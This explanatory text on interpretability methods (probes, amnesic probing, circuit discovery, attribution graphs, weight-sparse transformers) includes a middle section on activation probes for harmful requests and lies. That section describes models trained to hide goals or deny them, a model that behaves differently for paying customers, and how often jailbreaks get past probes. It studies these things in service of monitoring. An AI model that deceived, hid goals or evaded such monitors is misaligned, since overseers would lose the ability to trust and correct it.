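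The test has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. The second gives the network the property's correct value as an extra input and retrains the last step. If that restores the accuracy, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, in a setting where it could also see the word itself.

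| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
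| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The evidence that a model uses a property is strongest for parts of speech. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, and restoring it repaired the damage. A probe can also read the start of a phrase well, but removing that information does no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, although with six properties they could have detected only a strong one.

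The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Giving the relations back brought accuracy back to only 73.8%. When BERT could not see the word, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than exist, and accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether or not the directions were random.

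A small example shows how removing one property can destroy another. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two independent yes/no properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, along directions that are not at right angles:

$$h = z_1\,(1, 0) + z_2\,(0.6, 0.8)$$

The best linear probe for $z_1$ uses the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, along which the activation does not depend on $z_2$. After the procedure removes this direction, only one is left, and the activation along it is $0.6z_1 + z_2$. A threshold of 0.3 still gets $z_1$ right in three of the four cases, so the procedure removes that direction too. This leaves no directions, so $z_2$ is lost along with $z_1$.

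It would have been better to remove only the direction $(1, 0)$, the difference between the average activations with and without $z_1$. This erases $z_1$ in one step and leaves $0.8z_2$. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes this method and a related one because they should remove the target more precisely. But even precise removal can disrupt the network. Suppose a later neuron reads $z_2$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and has a threshold of 0.8. When only $z_2$ is true, the removal lowers the neuron's input from 1 to 0.64, so it no longer switches on.

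In language models, many directions can carry the same property. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions from models that argued for wrong answers, and found 20 to nearly 100 directions that encoded deception. Removing a single probe's direction would therefore leave the property readable, so an unchanged output would not show that the model did not use the property.

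### Detecting harmful requests

A developer who wants to catch harmful requests doesn't need to know whether the model uses the property a probe detects, as long as the probe is right often enough. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) and similar work also add very little computation, because they reuse activations the model has to compute anyway.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short attack prompts labelled by security experts, harmless security questions, ordinary user traffic and synthetic conversations. They tested the probes on different kinds of prompt, including some with more than 900,000 tokens of code around the request. The table compares a plain linear probe with the probe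 they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classifies the prompt from its text.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
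| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the score when the prompt also contains a million tokens of harmless code. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which a long prompt does not dilute. It takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the language model uses. These findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

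Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first stage of a larger system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the probe to recognise conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers succeeded against the probe. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separately trained language models did.

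In a month-long trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The system would therefore have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged. That is acceptable for a first filter, but a flag from the probe would be poor evidence of what any one user was asking for.

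A probe can perform well on familiar data and poorly on other data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training set but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new datasets. A few scored close to zero, meaning they put nearly every input in the wrong class. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the prompts.

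Some probes are less fragile. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a language model mixes up which obligation in a prompt belongs to which entity. Without retraining, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed.

### Detecting lies

A lie is harder to label than a harmful request because the researcher has to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses this with 13 models trained to hide something that their written reasoning reveals. One is trained to believe the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

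Cooney and colleagues compared lies by these models with lies that ordinary models tell when prompts instruct or pressure them to. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an existing probe. It fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the loss came from thresholds that no longer fitted. Even so, they conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

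The best evidence on the other side comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI. They trained larger probes, which combine many layers and tokens, on up to 152,980 transcripts with and without false statements. In simulated tasks where an agent secretly pursues a second goal, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model given only the agent's actions. They also tested the probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, and 83%, 81% and 63% for the others.

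These scores are limited evidence about hidden beliefs. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple test had a median AUROC of 91.3%, as good as the probe's 90.8%, so most of what the probe detected could also be read from the model's output probabilities.

The eighth model promotes a cloud provider to business customers only. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives could be a problem in deployment.

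A probe can even learn the wrong property perfectly. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so training data from honest contexts cannot separate the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that "truth" probes trained on such data had an AUROC near zero when the model lied, as expected if they were detecting the coming answer. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer, so information about the truth was present there, but the first probes were wrongly labeled "truth" probes.

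### Names first or conditions first

A researcher using a probe first chooses a name, such as "past tense" or "lie", and then tests whether the activations match it. A logical circuit first gives the conditions that determine the label, and someone then has to work out what those conditions mean. Snyder and Vishwanath did this by tallying which handwritten digits made each gate true.

The names given to gates and to probes both rest on a correlation in a sample and can fail on new data. The gate that seemed to exclude fours had memorised the training images, and the truth probes had tracked the model's answers instead of the truth. Even when its name is wrong, a gate still has an exact place in a formula for the label, whereas a probe may have found something unconnected to the label.

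Probes can, however, distinguish between networks that have the same logical circuit, such as the two loan networks. In the shortfall network, the hidden neuron is 2 when both income and debt fail the test and 1 when only one does, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 can pick out applicants who fail on both. In the pass network, the corresponding neuron is 0 for every refused applicant, so no probe on it can separate those who fail on both from the other refused applicants.

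### The logical circuit of a probe

If the activations come from a ReLU network, a linear probe has a logical circuit of its own. The probe flags an input when $p(h)$ reaches its threshold $t$, which is the same as

$$q(x) = w\cdot h^{(l)}(x) + b - \log\frac{t}{1-t} \ge 0$$

The function $q$ is a ReLU network with a single output, made up of the original layers up to layer $l$ followed by the probe as the last layer. The decomposition theorem therefore applies to $q$ as it does to the score $N$, and gives an OR of ANDs of linear inequalities that is true for exactly the inputs the probe flags. The probe has its own decision boundary, so the boundary states have to be worked out again for $q$.

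This follows from the theorem and is not the result of a published experiment. The formula would be as hard to compute and read as any other circuit for a network of that size. The construction does not cover transformers or ELMo's architecture, so it applies to none of the language models above.

On a small network, the formula can expose a misnamed probe. Suppose a researcher probes the pass network for high income, using a sample in which everyone over forty has a high income and nobody else does. The linear probe that separates the two groups by the widest margin ignores the income-and-debt neuron and applies a threshold of 0.5 to the age neuron. It is right about everyone in the sample, and about any new applicants from the same population. Its circuit follows from

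$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(A) - 0.5 = \max(-0.5,\; A - 0.5)$$

and consists of the single atom $A \ge 0.5$. Income does not appear in it. If age and income were independent, the probe would be right half the time, and if only younger people had high incomes, it would always be wrong.

The formula doesn't show whether the network uses the activation that the probe reads. For example, suppose we add a copy of the income-and-debt neuron to the pass network and give the copy an outgoing weight of zero. A probe on the copy with a threshold of 0.5 has the circuit $I + D \ge 1.5$, which is also the circuit of the network's label. The probe and the network therefore provably give the same output on every input, yet changing the copy's activation never changes a decision.

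## What does a mechanistic circuit show about a decision?

To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers have to change that activation and see whether the output changes. Mechanistic circuit analysis does this systematically, mostly in transformers.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read from this list and add their results to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLPs are small feedforward networks that process each token separately. The last layer turns the final numbers into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

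### From a behaviour to a circuit

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and contrasting inputs that differ only in the detail that should matter.
2. Divide the network into components, such as neurons or attention heads.
3. Replace one component's activation and measure how much the output changes.
4. Keep the components with large effects, then look for earlier components that affect those.
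5. Work out what each component does, for example from the tokens that activate it.
6. Test the finished circuit by ablating everything outside it.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activation. In the shortfall network for loans, the hidden neuron counts how many of the two conditions an applicant fails to meet. A researcher could ablate it by setting it to 0 or to its average over all applicants, which is 1.

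| Applicant | Neuron | Score | Score with neuron at 0 | Score with neuron at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 0 | 0.5, approve | 0.5, approve | −0.5, refuse |
| Meets one condition | 1 | −0.5, refuse | 0.5, approve | −0.5, refuse |

The neuron seems to matter only for the refusal under zero ablation and only for the approval under mean ablation. Both experiments are valid, but they compare the applicant with different alternatives, because a value of 0 represents an applicant who meets both conditions and a value of 1 represents one who meets only one. A claim that a component "matters" is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

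### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

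GPT-2 can also predict a word that is neither name, and it gave the right name an average probability of 49%. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, none repeated. They ablated a head by setting its output to its average over these sentences, which removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. They had also tried zero ablation, which gave noisy results.

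The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with a technique called path patching. It replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the output. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Three heads in the last layers raised the right name's logit the most. These heads read mainly from the right name, and they seemed to copy whatever name they read. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it read from a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

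Four earlier heads make the name movers read less from the repeated name, and several heads before those detect the repetition. The circuit therefore finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. It has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the analysis and never ablated them when testing the circuit. Ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not enough on their own.

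### Three tests of a circuit

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when every head outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. The faithfulness score is

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

and a lower score is better. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. Because both terms are averages, a circuit could be too high on half the sentences and too low on the other half and still look perfectly faithful. The score therefore says little about any one sentence.

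Faithfulness also does not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the same job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and defined a test of completeness. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

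should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the components in $K$ are ablated too. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond to damage in the same way. There are too many sets to check them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for bad cases found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect.

The third test, minimality, checks for components that the circuit does not need. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which

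$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can do better on one of the three tests and worse on another. A simpler circuit leaves out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, which can affect the output. Yet its faithfulness score of 0.1 means that it is closer to the model's average than the full circuit is.

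Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If it finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these altered sentences.

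### Why one search finds half a gate

Backup heads are easy to miss because ablating one component at a time has little effect when another can replace it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with three kinds of gate, whose inputs are the activations of earlier components.

A researcher can search for a circuit in two ways. Noising starts with a normal, or clean, run of the model and replaces activations with corrupted ones, such as those from a contrasting sentence. Denoising starts with a corrupted run and restores clean activations. Chen and colleagues tested both on a tiny network in which two attention heads feed one unit. Each head outputs 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, except in the ADDER, where the second head outputs 1.5 when clean. The sum of the two outputs is $x$.

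| Gate | Output of the unit | Both heads clean | One clean | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts in the column where both heads are clean. Corrupting either head of the AND gate lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the search finds both heads. It misses both heads of the OR gate, because corrupting only one leaves the output unchanged. Denoising starts in the last column, where both heads are corrupted. Restoring one head changes the output of the OR gate but not the AND gate, so this search finds only the OR gate's heads. Both searches find the whole ADDER, because each head affects the output independently.

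Many search programs are greedy, meaning they keep each harmless change before testing the next component. In the OR gate, a greedy noising search first corrupts one head. This has no effect on the output, so the search leaves that head corrupted. Corrupting the second head then lowers the output to 0, so the search includes only the second head in the circuit. If it tests the heads in the opposite order, it includes only the first. A faster kind of program estimates every effect from gradients in one run, but it finds neither head because the slope of the OR unit at $x = 2$ is zero.

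A noising search tests whether a component is necessary while all the others work normally, and a denoising search tests whether it is sufficient while all the others are corrupted. In an OR gate with both heads clean, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. Compiled circuits have the same distinction between sufficient and necessary reasons, but a program can check every combination of a compiled circuit's inputs.

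Chen and colleagues also prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one connection from each OR gate. A program that looks for a small, faithful circuit therefore scores better by leaving out backups. Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search, then combining the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs.

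The proofs assume that each gate feeds directly into the output and is one of these three types. A unit that needs any two of its three inputs fits none of them. Corrupting one input doesn't change the output when all three are clean, and restoring one doesn't change it when all three are corrupted. Both searches therefore miss all three inputs if they test one component at a time. If greedy versions of the searches test the inputs in the same order, they find the same two and miss the other one.

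Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections in GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the indirect-object task. They searched for circuits using greedy search, gradient estimates, and trained masks that select connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined search had found more of what the model uses. Its results also varied less between random starts. For 5,000-connection circuits on the indirect-object task, two runs disagreed on an average of about 510 fewer connections with trained masks, 127 fewer with greedy search and 15 fewer with gradient estimates.

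The gates also matched Wang and colleagues' findings. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. But the proportions of gate types depended on the method. Greedy search found almost equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while trained masks found mostly ADDERs. These proportions are therefore poor evidence of how the model is built.

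The combined circuits were no more faithful overall than the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues' proof predicts this, since one connection per OR gate is enough for faithfulness. They acknowledge that the result makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and single neurons can each do unrelated jobs in different sentences. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore replace the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of a language model's MLPs. It has millions of units, called features, and is penalized during training so that only a few are active on any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital"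 or places in Texas.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term to each MLP's output, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each token, at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, this is true only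 for that prompt, because the error terms change with the input.

The exact match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, because even an untrained transcoder would match perfectly once its errors were added back. The relevant measure is how much of the output depends on features and how much on error terms.

With attention frozen, each feature affects later ones linearly. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, its contribution is

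$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt through the features to the output. It thus assigns scores to steps inside the network, while methods such as SHAP assign them only to the input. In a representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens by way of features, and the rest started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. A program then removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and researchers group the remaining features by hand.

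### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also operated alongside this two-step route.

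To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the model only associated Dallas with Austin.

More detailed predictions are less reliable. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

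Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The failures have several causes. When the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. That step depended on attention patterns, which the method freezes and doesn't explain. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

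The tests of the graphs also have limitations. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer.

Lindsey and colleagues use interventions that are stronger than an ordinary ablation. They often set a group of features to the negative of its original value, which may not occur on any real prompt, and they usually report the range of layers with the largest effect. Some agreement between the circuit and the intervention results is automatic, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

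Anthropic has since released open-source tools for the method and used them on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this manual work by grouping features automatically.

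*DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders for image generators. Their normalised squared error, which is 0 for a perfect imitation, ranged from 0.001 to 0.029 in the part of one generator that processes text and from 0.04 to 0.23 in the part that processes the image. An explanation of the image part could therefore leave out much more of the computation than an explanation of the text part.

### Networks with almost no connections

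A graph of a replacement model may not describe the original, so another option is to train an original model that people can read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and a circuit can consist of the model's own neurons and weights.

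They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values over the training data. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity on these tasks.

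In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This task uses 9 of them, and the others could matter in different code.

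Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This can fail on long lists, because the same number of open brackets gives a lower average as the list grows. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

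Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. It also closed a simple list with too many brackets when they put unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. These are better tests than repeating an ablation on similar prompts, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs they had not used to find it. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This makes the prediction more useful, but it doesn't prove that those models compute an average in the same way.

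Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

To get around this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary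 models.

### The case for a partial account

These experiments measure how much replacing certain activations in a stated way changes the output on a sample of inputs, so they do not establish what the network does on every input. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and when they repeated both names, some attention heads read from tokens that their explanation had not covered. Stronger guarantees require a different kind of argument, such as a proof that covers a whole region of inputs.

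Defenders of the method reply that a partial account is still valuable when no complete one exists. Exact methods do not yet work on language models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the work to biology, where researchers also study complex systems that nobody designed part by part. A biologist can learn what an organ does, and how to treat it, without a complete description of the organism.

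Circuit analysis can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A probe could have detected the planned word, but only if someone had already guessed that it might be there. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

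This is a good argument for using circuits to discover mechanisms and to change what a model does, but a much weaker one for using them to show that a mechanism is absent. In the poems where no planning features were found, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety audits. If their method found no sign of deception or a hidden goal, they would treat this as only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

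## Can a mechanistic circuit be unique or proved correct?

When researchers find a set of components that reproduces a behaviour, a different set might reproduce it just as well. To be certain, they would have to try every alternative, which is possible only in a tiny network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and examined all of its subnetworks.

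### Many explanations of one XOR network

They judged each subnetwork by its circuit error, the share of inputs it labels differently from the full network. Dozens had an error of zero.

A researcher then has to work out what the neurons in a subnetwork compute, for example by translating each neuron's activations into true and false and assigning the neuron a logic gate. This mapping is consistent if the gates give the right values for every input. A typical error-free subnetwork had hundreds of consistent mappings.

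The XOR network of three step units, used earlier as an example of compilation, is small enough to show where this variety comes from.

| $A$ | $B$ | First hidden neuron ($A + B \ge 1$) | Second hidden neuron ($A + B \le 1$) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | on | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | on | on | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | on | on | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | on | off | 0 |

The first hidden neuron computes $A$ OR $B$ if "on" means true, and the opposite if "on" means false. The second hidden neuron can also be read either way, which makes four combinations. The output neuron turns on only when both hidden neurons are on, so it looks like an AND. But because the hidden neurons are never both off, the gate "both hidden neurons are in the same state" fits the table equally well. With two possible output gates for each of the four combinations, this network has eight consistent mappings.

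An interchange intervention can rule out four of them. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, the source. The proposed algorithm predicts what should happen when the corresponding variable changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the prediction is right:

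$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{\text{base, source}}\left[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\right]$$

Suppose the base is $A = B = 1$, where the second hidden neuron is off, and the first hidden neuron takes its value from the source $A = B = 0$, where the first is off. Both neurons are now off, a state no ordinary input can produce. The AND gate predicts an output of 0, the "same state" gate predicts 1, and the network outputs 0. The two gates disagree on only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source, so for the first hidden neuron the AND gate has an IIA of 1 and the "same state" gate has 15/16.

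The four surviving mappings differ only in whether "on" means true or false, so they describe the same computation. But IIA does not always narrow the candidates to one computation. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and searching the network for activations that could represent the algorithms' variables. Several algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and one algorithm could reach it in several places in the network.

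Both results are easy to reproduce in the step-unit network. An algorithm that counts the true inputs and checks whether the count is one also has an IIA of 1, if we map the count to the two hidden neurons together. If we added a layer that only copied these neurons, we could map the count to either layer. These alternatives are compatible, because the count is a coarser description of the same steps and the copy carries the same value. But it would still be wrong to claim to have found *the* place where the network computes something.

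XOR has only four inputs, so a subnetwork can match all of them by luck. A task with more inputs rules out more subnetworks, but a larger network also contains far more subnetworks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in language models, where carrying out a circuit analysis in different ways can produce several circuits for one behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness is necessary. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one correctly predicts the network's behaviour or lets them change it. If they think real understanding requires a single explanation, they could adopt stricter criteria. They could also require an explanation to pass several complementary tests, as an existing framework for "inner interpretability" does. The small XOR network supports combining tests, because half of its consistent mappings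 failed when an intervention put the neurons into a new state.

### Sixteen circuits for one variable

Another way to choose among faithful circuits is to prefer the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. Its output is the XOR of

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

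where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the whole network computes $x_2$. Removing a node means replacing its value with 0, and a circuit is faithful if it still computes $x_2$ on all four inputs.

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful. A faithful set can contain $v_1$ and either both or neither of the nodes in each cancelling pair. It can also leave out $v_1$ and contain exactly one node from each pair, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. In both cases, $v_6$ is optional.

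| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

The paper's example for the weakest grade, the set $v_1$ to $v_5$, is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. The paper mistakenly describes the set as not minimal in any sense stricter than that grade.

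The slip matters because a greedy search that starts with all six nodes can remove only $v_6$, whatever order it follows. It ends with five nodes, although one would be enough, because removing the first node of a cancelling pair breaks the circuit until the second is removed too.

The smallest circuit is not necessarily the best description of what the network does. The node $v_1$ computes $x_2$ by itself, and so do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together. A researcher who found only the circuit with $v_2$ and $v_4$ might predict that removing $v_1$ from the full network would not change the output, but the output would always be 0. In the full network all five nodes affect the output, even though the effects of four of them cancel out.

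Compiled circuits avoid this problem. With the variable order fixed, the only reduced OBDD here is a single test of $x_2$, though it doesn't show which of the network's nodes carry $x_2$. Fixing the order is harmless because the diagrams for other orders represent the same function. But a convention for choosing one mechanistic circuit, such as taking the smallest, would hide that the others also work.

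### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

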